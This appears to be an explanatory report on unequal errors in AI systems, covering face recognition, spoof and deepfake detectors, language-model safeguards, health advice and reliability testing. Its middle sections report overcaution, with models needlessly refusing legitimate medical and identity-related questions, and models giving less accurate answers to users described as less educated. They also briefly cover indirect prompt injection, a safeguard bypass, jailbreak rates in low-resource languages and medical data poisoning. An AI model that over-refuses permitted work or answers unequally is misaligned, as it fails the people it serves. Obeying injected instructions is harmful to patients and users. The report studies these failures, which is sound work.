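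At this threshold, about one in 72 Nigerian women over 65 could pass as another woman from the same group. Such a false match would expose the woman being impersonated to identity theft, but it would not lock her out. These figures come from one algorithm, and the size of the differences varies greatly between algorithms, but Grother reports that most of those submitted to the evaluation show some demographic variation in false matches. NIST's 2019 report found higher rates among women, East Asian and African people, and the very young and old. Some Chinese algorithms have low rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the difference.

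False matches do shut people out when a system searches a watchlist. If the list has N people and each comparison has a false match rate of FMR, the chance of wrongly flagging a visitor who is not on it is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or approximately N × FMR when that product is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 people and a false match rate of one in a million. The casino would wrongly flag one visitor in 2,000, or five a day if it had 10,000 daily visitors. If the rate were 100 times higher for one group, and everyone on the list belonged to that group, the casino would flag about one in 20 innocent visitors. In one of NIST's search tests, an algorithm produced false positives for about 1 in 16 East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men.

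The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to confront innocent customers and ban some of them from stores. Regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors by March 2026.

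According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Too little light can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and too much can wash out those of a fair-skinned person. A camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm can give pairs of different people in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another.

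The 2019 report, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces in part, found that false matches differed much more between groups than false non-matches did. Unequal rejection rates, as in the worked example, were therefore the smaller problem in NIST's tests. The differences in rejection rates may be larger in everyday use, where photographs are worse. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites a study of 11 photo kiosks in which people with darker skin had slower transactions and lower similarity scores when matched against their own photographs. But it also cites an experiment suggesting that skin tone was not the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans.

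Age can matter more than sex or skin tone. Grother reports a search test in which an algorithm had to recognise people ten years after their first photograph. Among those first photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. An identity system that kept using childhood photographs would wrongly reject many young adults because their faces had changed.

### Detecting masks, photos and deepfakes

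Photos of people's faces are easy to copy from social media, so many systems also check whether a live person is in front of the camera. This check, called presentation attack detection, looks for signs of a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. It can mistakenly accept a fake or reject a real person.

*Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues that compared detector errors across groups. When a detector accepted between 0.5% and 1% of fakes, the share of real people it rejected could differ by up to 6 percentage points between men and women. The difference between people with and without a fringe was up to 30 points. An audit limited to legally protected groups would miss the effect of hairstyle.

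Because a user has to pass both checks, errors in spoof detection add to errors in recognition. If the errors are independent,

total rejection rate = 1 − (1 − rejection rate of spoof detector) × (1 − false non-match rate).

Suppose the spoof detector rejects 2% of real users in group A and 8% in group B. With the original face recognition threshold, the two checks together would reject 3.0% of real users in group A and 11.1% in group B. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* gives 10% as a common upper limit for false rejections in face recognition, so the combined system would exceed the limit only for group B. If poor lighting caused both errors, the same people would fail both checks and the totals would be a little lower.

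*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) cites studies finding significantly higher error rates for darker-skinned people. One cause is that dark skin reflects less light, which weakens the fine texture that many detectors use to distinguish skin from paper. Another, which is easier to correct, is that training sets contain too few dark-skinned people. A data augmentation method called FairSWAP improved results across groups without reducing detection accuracy, so at least some of the inequality does not come from a trade-off with security.

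Errors can also leave one group less protected. *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing* (2022) cites a study of iris scanners that found spoof detection protected women less well than it protected men.

Deepfake detectors look for signs that software generated or altered an image. *AI-Face* (2024) tested 12 of them on a large collection of real and AI-generated faces. The table shows results for four of the detectors. An error gap is the largest difference between groups in how often a detector gives a particular verdict on real or fake images. The accuracy gap is the difference between a detector's highest and lowest overall accuracy across groups. All figures are in percentage points.

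| Detector | Designed for fairness | Error gap by skin tone | Error gap by age | Accuracy gap by skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | No | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| UCF | No | 17.3 | 47.5 | 1.9 |
| DAW-FDD | Yes | 14.1 | 45.5 | 1.7 |
| PG-FDD | Yes | 6.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 |

The detector UCF's accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between skin tones, but its error gap was 17.3 points. Accuracy can be similar across groups when one group has more real faces wrongly rejected and another has more fakes wrongly accepted. Using a fairness method did not guarantee equal results, and UnivFD, which used none, had the smallest error gaps of all 12 detectors.

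### Reducing the unequal errors

In the worked example, lowering the original threshold by half a standard deviation for group B only would reduce that group's rejection rate from 3.4% to 1%. The effect on security depends on impostors' scores. If these are the same in both groups, group B's false match rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600, so attempts to impersonate its members are about six times as likely to succeed. If impostors' scores are also half a standard deviation lower in group B, the new threshold only corrects for the shift in scores, and both groups have the same false match and false rejection rates.

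NIST's results suggest that many groups need the opposite correction, a stricter threshold. Women and people of African or East Asian origin often have higher false match rates, so giving them equal security would mean rejecting more genuine users. Separate thresholds also require the operator to record or guess each person's group, and thresholds for broad groups can fail people who belong to more than one. For example, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites research finding larger errors for older African women, which a threshold for women or for Africans alone would not fully correct.

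**Better sensors and algorithms.** Better lighting and an adjustable camera can raise legitimate users' match scores without making impersonation easier. In the example, raising group B's average score to match group A's would give both groups a 1% rejection rate at the original threshold. These changes would reduce false matches much less, since false matches persist even in excellent photographs. Reducing them requires a better algorithm. Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large demographic differences and to replace old ones regularly, though each replacement needs new testing.

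People whom a face recognition camera repeatedly rejects can instead use an identity card with a cryptographic chip and a PIN, which does not depend on skin tone, age or hairstyle. Some will lose the card or forget the PIN. If using the card is much slower, the group that the camera wrongly rejects more often still gets worse service.

The alternative for people who fail a face check has to be about as secure as the check itself, because an attacker can fail on purpose to reach it. Asking a guard to compare the person with a photograph may not be secure enough. Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the checker is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar demographic group.

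## Do the safeguards on language models work equally well for all users?

Safeguards on language models do not work equally well for all users. A safeguard can fail by letting the model help with a harmful request or by making it refuse a legitimate one. The risk of either error depends on the user's language and dialect, the identity they mention and the subject they ask about.

### The operating point of a refusal

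Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer. A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a "Defensive" version that treats borderline content as unsafe and a "Permissive" version that treats it as safe. A refusal differs from abstention because the safeguard may withhold a correct answer.

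The more harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold for blocking a request should be, as with a sepsis alarm. If helping one attacker did a million times as much harm as refusing one honest user, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, which could include almost every biology question.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to do this because misuse could be catastrophic, although it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. In Anthropic's products, a less capable model answers the blocked requests.

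Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar approach to cybersecurity. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. The margin weakens attacks because someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine programming requests.

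Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured what the launch settings meant for medicine.

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist board exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Findings of biomedical papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
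| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Difficulty does not explain Fable 5's refusals, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that it refused or got wrong.

The refusals also affected some groups of patients more than others. When the researchers reworded the rare disease questions more neutrally, the model still refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused 48.8% of cases from another collection, and the ones it answered mostly involved adults with autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these rates to the original wording, but the counts match the neutral wording. The researchers used Anthropic's programming interface, where no fallback model answered the blocked questions.

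In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. If the reduction applied evenly, refusals on the licensing exam would drop from 17.4% to about 3%, but the rate for some diseases could have changed little. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. According to Anthropic's support pages, classifiers still check every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

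Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, by contrast, reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects in the company's own tests. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, which probably explains much of the difference. A hospital that relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate how often the complete product refuses legitimate requests.

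The system card also shows how instructions can move an operating point. It compares each model without standing instructions to the same model on Claude.ai, where a hidden prompt includes safety instructions.

| | Harmful help, no instructions | Harmful help, Claude.ai | Needless refusals, no instructions | Needless refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
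| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions reduced harmful help in every model and increased needless refusals. If one in 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful, the website's instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 per million sensitive requests and cause about 3,400 needless refusals. Some of the answers counted as harmful are debatable. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without instructions came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave detailed advice on reducing the danger.

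A better model can both refuse fewer harmless requests and help with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 downloadable models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation between the rates of these two errors. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and helped with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.70% and helped with 11.70%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

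Needless refusals of medical questions are now rare in most models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and 18 refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about a patient's care, and Fable 5 refused three about neurodegenerative disease. Opus 5's refusal rate of 1.6% is low, but a question about medication can be urgent. *CLINIC* (2025) describes a way to test for needless refusals, using safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill cancer cells".

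*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that refusals left people who turn to chatbots for mental health support feeling insulted or watched. One participant was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot said it could not give medical advice. Participants wanted the model to ask what a person means before refusing. That would help honest users, but an attacker could lie in response.

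### Languages

The best-known evidence that safeguards are weaker outside English is now dated. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues in which a widely used model's safeguards failed less than 1% of the time in English but 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little training text. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

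Newer models differ in which language their safeguards fail most often. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages to models from five developers, ten times each. They tested most models at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations did worst in English. The Grok models, for example, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Few of Grok's safe answers resulted from failing to understand the request.

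Those 22 configurations came from only three model families, and 16 were Grok. On a second set of harmful requests, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but fewer of those were Grok and more were GPT. The weakest language therefore depends on both the model and the test. In an international exercise with human graders, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

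Part of the reason may be how models represent harm. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational and does not explain why some models do worst in English.

The gap between languages is clearer in content moderation. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in 11 languages, using statements that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Some statements were hateful but contained no slurs or insults, and others were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows results for three of the systems: a list of offensive words and two recent language models built for moderation.

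| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless statements flagged** | | | |
| Word list | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| **Hateful statements missed** | | | |
| Word list | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

All three systems flagged harmless statements least often in Hindi because they recognised so little of the language. Auditors who counted only false flags would therefore wrongly conclude that the systems treated Hindi speakers best. Changing the threshold would mostly exchange false flags for missed hateful statements, or the reverse, because both language models ranked hateful Hindi statements above harmless ones only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

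Using larger models improved hate speech moderation far more in some languages than in others. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. In Arabic it rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The developers built these models to check requests to chatbots, so the models might do better at that task than at moderating hate speech.

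Refusals of medical questions can vary by language too. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 16 questions in total, including six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused two, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none, so this disparity has nearly disappeared in newer models.

### Dialects and stated identities

Moderation systems can also misread dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. The error came partly from human labels. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

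Some moderation models still make a related error by flagging reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in solidarity. The small version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of harmless uses. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, also flagged reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates and assigned much the same hazard categories to affectionate and abusive uses.

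Chatbots may treat dialect differently than moderation systems do. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two downloadable models to complete 2,219 sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. In some versions, the user identified as Black, Singaporean or white. In others, the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English without mentioning identity. The models refused more often when the user said "I'm Black" and almost never when the instruction was in dialect.

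Dialect users received fewer refusals. The answers they received were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. A moderation system could therefore remove a person's harmless posts while a chatbot gives the same person less protection. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and did not recruit native speakers, so real conversations may produce different results.

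Naming a group can also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to answer a user who expressed pride in being Jewish. Protection was also uneven. Airavata complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group. The models in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) refused requests for harmful content most often when it was about Jews and Muslims and least often when it was about Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Americans, Canadians and the French.

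*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) added short user biographies to factual questions. Models of that period answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and Claude withheld more information from users described as less educated.

Some differences in treatment are deliberate. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. This lets most adults keep a permissive setting. But if the flagging system misread one dialect more often than others, speakers of that dialect would get the stricter setting more often.

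### Health advice

A model can also answer every patient but advise them unequally. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same clinical case repeatedly and changing only the patient's background. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the largest such test, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs.

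The models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences, and unnecessary procedures can injure patients.

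*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found similar problems in three Chinese models, whose diagnoses, treatment plans and assessments of patients' needs varied with patients' social characteristics. Bias related to sex, ethnicity, income and insurance was more frequent than bias related to education.

Another danger in triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, is that a model could miss an emergency. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* compared models' decisions with those of staff in a database of hundreds of thousands of cases. The models tended to avoid assigning the most urgent level, which could delay care for the sickest patients.

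Changing only the patient's race or sex also changed the urgency the models assigned, on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10. Claude 3 Haiku gave Asian men an average of 2.50 and American Indian men 2.80. For o3-mini, the averages for these three groups differed by less than 0.03. These models are now old, but the results show that two models from one developer can favour different groups, so a hospital cannot assume that a new version will have the same bias as the last.

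### False evidence, hidden instructions and poisoned data

Health chatbots often read documents before they answer, and the documents may be wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found that it often misled them. None of the 1,600 answers checked was a refusal, even when the treatment was potentially hazardous. A safeguard that looks for malicious requests offers little help here, because the user's question is legitimate and only the evidence is false.

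A document can also contain hidden instructions meant for the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so about one attack in 480 still succeeded against Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The tests did not focus on medical records, where one altered instruction could affect a patient's treatment.

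Poisoning puts falsehoods into the model itself by corrupting its training text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a large public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have used those tests to identify them. The researchers' defence checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of harmful content.

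### Safeguards for downloadable models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and train it further. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or modify the weights after training to suppress what the model has learned.

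*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering text on dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons, out of training data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, of further training designed to restore that knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing changes made after training. If the difference were a factor of 100, changes made after training would fail after about 100 steps where filtering lasted 10,000.

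Even 300 million tokens is a small amount for an organisation that can train large models, so filtering mainly delays a capable attacker rather than stopping one. Filtering also has to happen before training, whereas a developer can modify the weights of a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering complements circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts producing harmful content.

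*Deep Ignorance* found no loss of general ability from filtering, but a general score can miss the loss of specialised knowledge. The protein study removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Performance fell selectively on tasks involving viral proteins, and it fell further in larger models. That was the intended effect, but knowledge of viral proteins also helps in developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, so much of the harm falls on medical researchers in those fields.

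A company that hosts its own model can lessen this drawback by relaxing the safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but gives vetted life scientists more freedom in biology. This approach doesn't work when the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, because the model then lacks it for every user.

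## How much testing would show that all three properties hold?

Testing can show that a system rarely fails in any group, but the number of cases needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate or the group gets smaller. Attack resistance needs a different kind of test because attackers don't pick their inputs at random.

### Passing a test without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. Its chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester chooses n so that a system failing at that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

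(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is about 3/p. A group that makes up 2% of patients accounts for about one in 50 randomly sampled cases, so supporting the same claim about that group takes about 50 times as many random cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases without a failure | Random cases if the claim covers a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
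| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |

These are minimums. A single failure during the test raises the required number of cases from 30,000 to about 47,000, and a second raises it to about 63,000. The cases also have to be independent, so 96 scores for one patient in one day do not count as 96 cases. If one reference diagnosis in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect system will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 cases.

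A sepsis alarm that misses about one case in five fails far more often than these rates, so a hospital would measure its miss rate instead of trying to show that it is close to zero. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 septic patients. If 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, a hospital would have to randomly sample about 424,000 encounters to find that many in a group that makes up 2% of encounters. That is more than twice as many as Dutta and colleagues studied at Mass General Brigham.

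### Life-critical software

For a device that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours instead of cases. Ruling out a failure rate above one per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 device-years. A million devices in use would accumulate that in about four months, but any failures during that time would affect real users.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter. With one copy on test, the average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it would be 114 years.

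They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models can have the same problem. Benz and colleagues found that different networks tend to fail on the same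 classes of image.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly but runs quickly in a test. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A sepsis model can process stored records much faster than patients arrive, but the hospital would still need enough different patients with known outcomes.

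Ashmore (2014) replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible, since Butler and Finelli's objection applies to extremely low failure rates.

### Driving

US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of confirming it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

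*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. It matters little for the 11 billion figure because a fleet that drove that far would have about 99 deaths. It would matter for a car so much safer than human drivers that it had very few deaths.

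Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three crashes instead of 58. That result required far fewer miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference between Waymo and human drivers is very large.

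Dividing the miles by city weakens the evidence, just as dividing patients by group does. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier study of about 50 million miles, found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so this is weak evidence that the cars were worse there.

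### Ways to reduce the testing

Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add prior evidence, such as a verified backup system that can stop the car. Let p be the human death rate and θ the prior probability that the car has a rate of ε or lower, where ε is a hundredth of p. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining doubt, which is that the car might be only just worse than human drivers. With no deaths, the distance for 95% confidence is then about

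n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

A prior probability of 90% reduces the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million, while a prior probability of 10% raises it to 476 million. At 95%, the formula requires no driving, so the result is only as reliable as the prior evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a co-author of the study acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove.

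Simulation can test dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about known types of crashes, but a simulator may leave out the same hazards that the car's developers overlooked.

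Targeted sampling is the most useful option for fairness. A tester who recruits directly from the 2% group needs 30,000 of its members instead of 1.5 million random patients, and can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group by its real share. Martin and colleagues similarly recruited extra patients with darker skin to test oximeters. The patients still have to be typical of their group, so recruiting only at a specialist clinic, for example, could give a misleading result.

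Staged release gathers evidence from limited use before a system spreads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that selling self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save 1.1 million lives by 2070, if the cars then kept improving. But by Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so whoever approved the first sales would have to rely on other evidence.

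Each stage also brings new conditions. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If engineers are 99% sure that it will be at least as safe there, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version, and similar reasoning applies to a sepsis alarm that moves to another hospital.

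### Why random tests cannot show attack resistance

Suppose one in a billion plausible alterations to a patient's record would make the alarm miss that patient. A tester who tries a million alterations at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who makes small changes and keeps those that lower the alarm's score might find one in a few hundred steps.

The tester still chooses patients at random, then searches for the most damaging alteration for each one. The result may be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative or because the search missed an alteration that works. Testing more patients reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

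A good search is adaptive, meaning the tester designs the attack around the particular defence. *GF-Score* cites a 2018 study by Anish Athalye and colleagues, which showed that many defences had only hidden the gradients that standard attacks follow, so the models looked secure until someone attacked them another way. AutoAttack, a widely used set of complementary attacks, makes testers less likely to be misled like this, but no fixed set can cover every defence.

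Certification proves mathematically that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a particular input. Attacks give a minimum failure rate, and certificates for correct answers give a maximum. Suppose an attack succeeds on 120 of 1,000 patients, and certificates cover correct answers for 700. The failure rate under attack for these 1,000 patients is between 12% and 30%, because the model may or may not fail on the other 180.

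A certificate holds only within its stated limit, which is often a mathematical distance. A certificate against small changes to every number in a record does not cover an intruder who replaces one blood result. Certificates also tend to be conservative, so many of the 180 undecided patients may be safe.

### Certified robustness by class

GF-Score measures certified robustness separately for each class, without running any attacks. It gives each image a score of

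√(π/2) × max(0, probability of the correct class − highest probability of a wrong class)

and treats the score as a lower bound on the alteration needed to change the answer. It then averages the scores within each class. On 17 models trained on CIFAR-10, cats were the weakest class in 13 and dogs in the other four. Two of five ImageNet models had a class with a score of zero.

GF-Score concludes that more robust models tend to be less fair, because the gap between their best and worst classes is larger. Its results for two of the CIFAR-10 models show why that conclusion depends on the measure of fairness.

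| | Wu2020 | Augustin2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Score of worst class | 0.047 | 0.218 |
| Gini coefficient (0 means equal) | 0.194 | 0.142 |

Wu2020 has the smallest gap of all 17 models, but only because it protects every class poorly. Augustin2020 has the largest gap, yet its worst class scores more than four times as high as Wu2020's, and its scores are more equal in proportion to their average. A buyer who chose the model with the smallest gap would get weaker protection, even for the worst class.

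The scores are more useful for comparing models than as literal guarantees. One ImageNet model's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.58 when the researchers changed its temperature, a setting that rescales its confidence without changing its answers. An attack that changes the model's answer would work equally well at either temperature. A class average can also hide individual images with no protection.

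The study also uses a larger margin of error when checking several classes at once. With 1,000 images per class, the margin is 0.054 for a single class but 0.069 if all ten estimates must fall within it. Wu2020's worst score is smaller than both margins.

### A joint test of the sepsis alarm

Separate tests can miss a failure that affects one group only under certain conditions. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, recommend checking subgroups, robustness and multiple comparisons. A hospital can combine these checks in one table, with a row for each group and a column for each condition:

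- **Clean:** unaltered records from the hospital's usual patients.
- **Shifted:** records from another hospital or a later period.
- **Attacked:** the clean records after the most damaging alteration that testers can find within a clinically plausible limit.
- **Abstaining:** the clean records, with the model allowed to pass uncertain cases to a reviewer. A case counts as missed if neither the model nor the reviewer flags it in time.

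The counts below are invented. They show how many septic patients the alarm missed at a threshold chosen before the test, in a hospital that could find only 100 septic women under 65. Brackets give confidence intervals.

| Group | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 65 and over | 72 of 400: 18% (13–24%) | 88 of 400: 22% (17–29%) | 140 of 400: 35% (28–42%) | 60 of 400: 15% (10–21%) |
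| Women 65 and over | 76 of 400: 19% (14–25%) | 92 of 400: 23% (17–30%) | 152 of 400: 38% (31–45%) | 64 of 400: 16% (11–22%) |
| Men under 65 | 80 of 400: 20% (15–27%) | 100 of 400: 25% (19–32%) | 160 of 400: 40% (33–47%) | 68 of 400: 17% (12–23%) |
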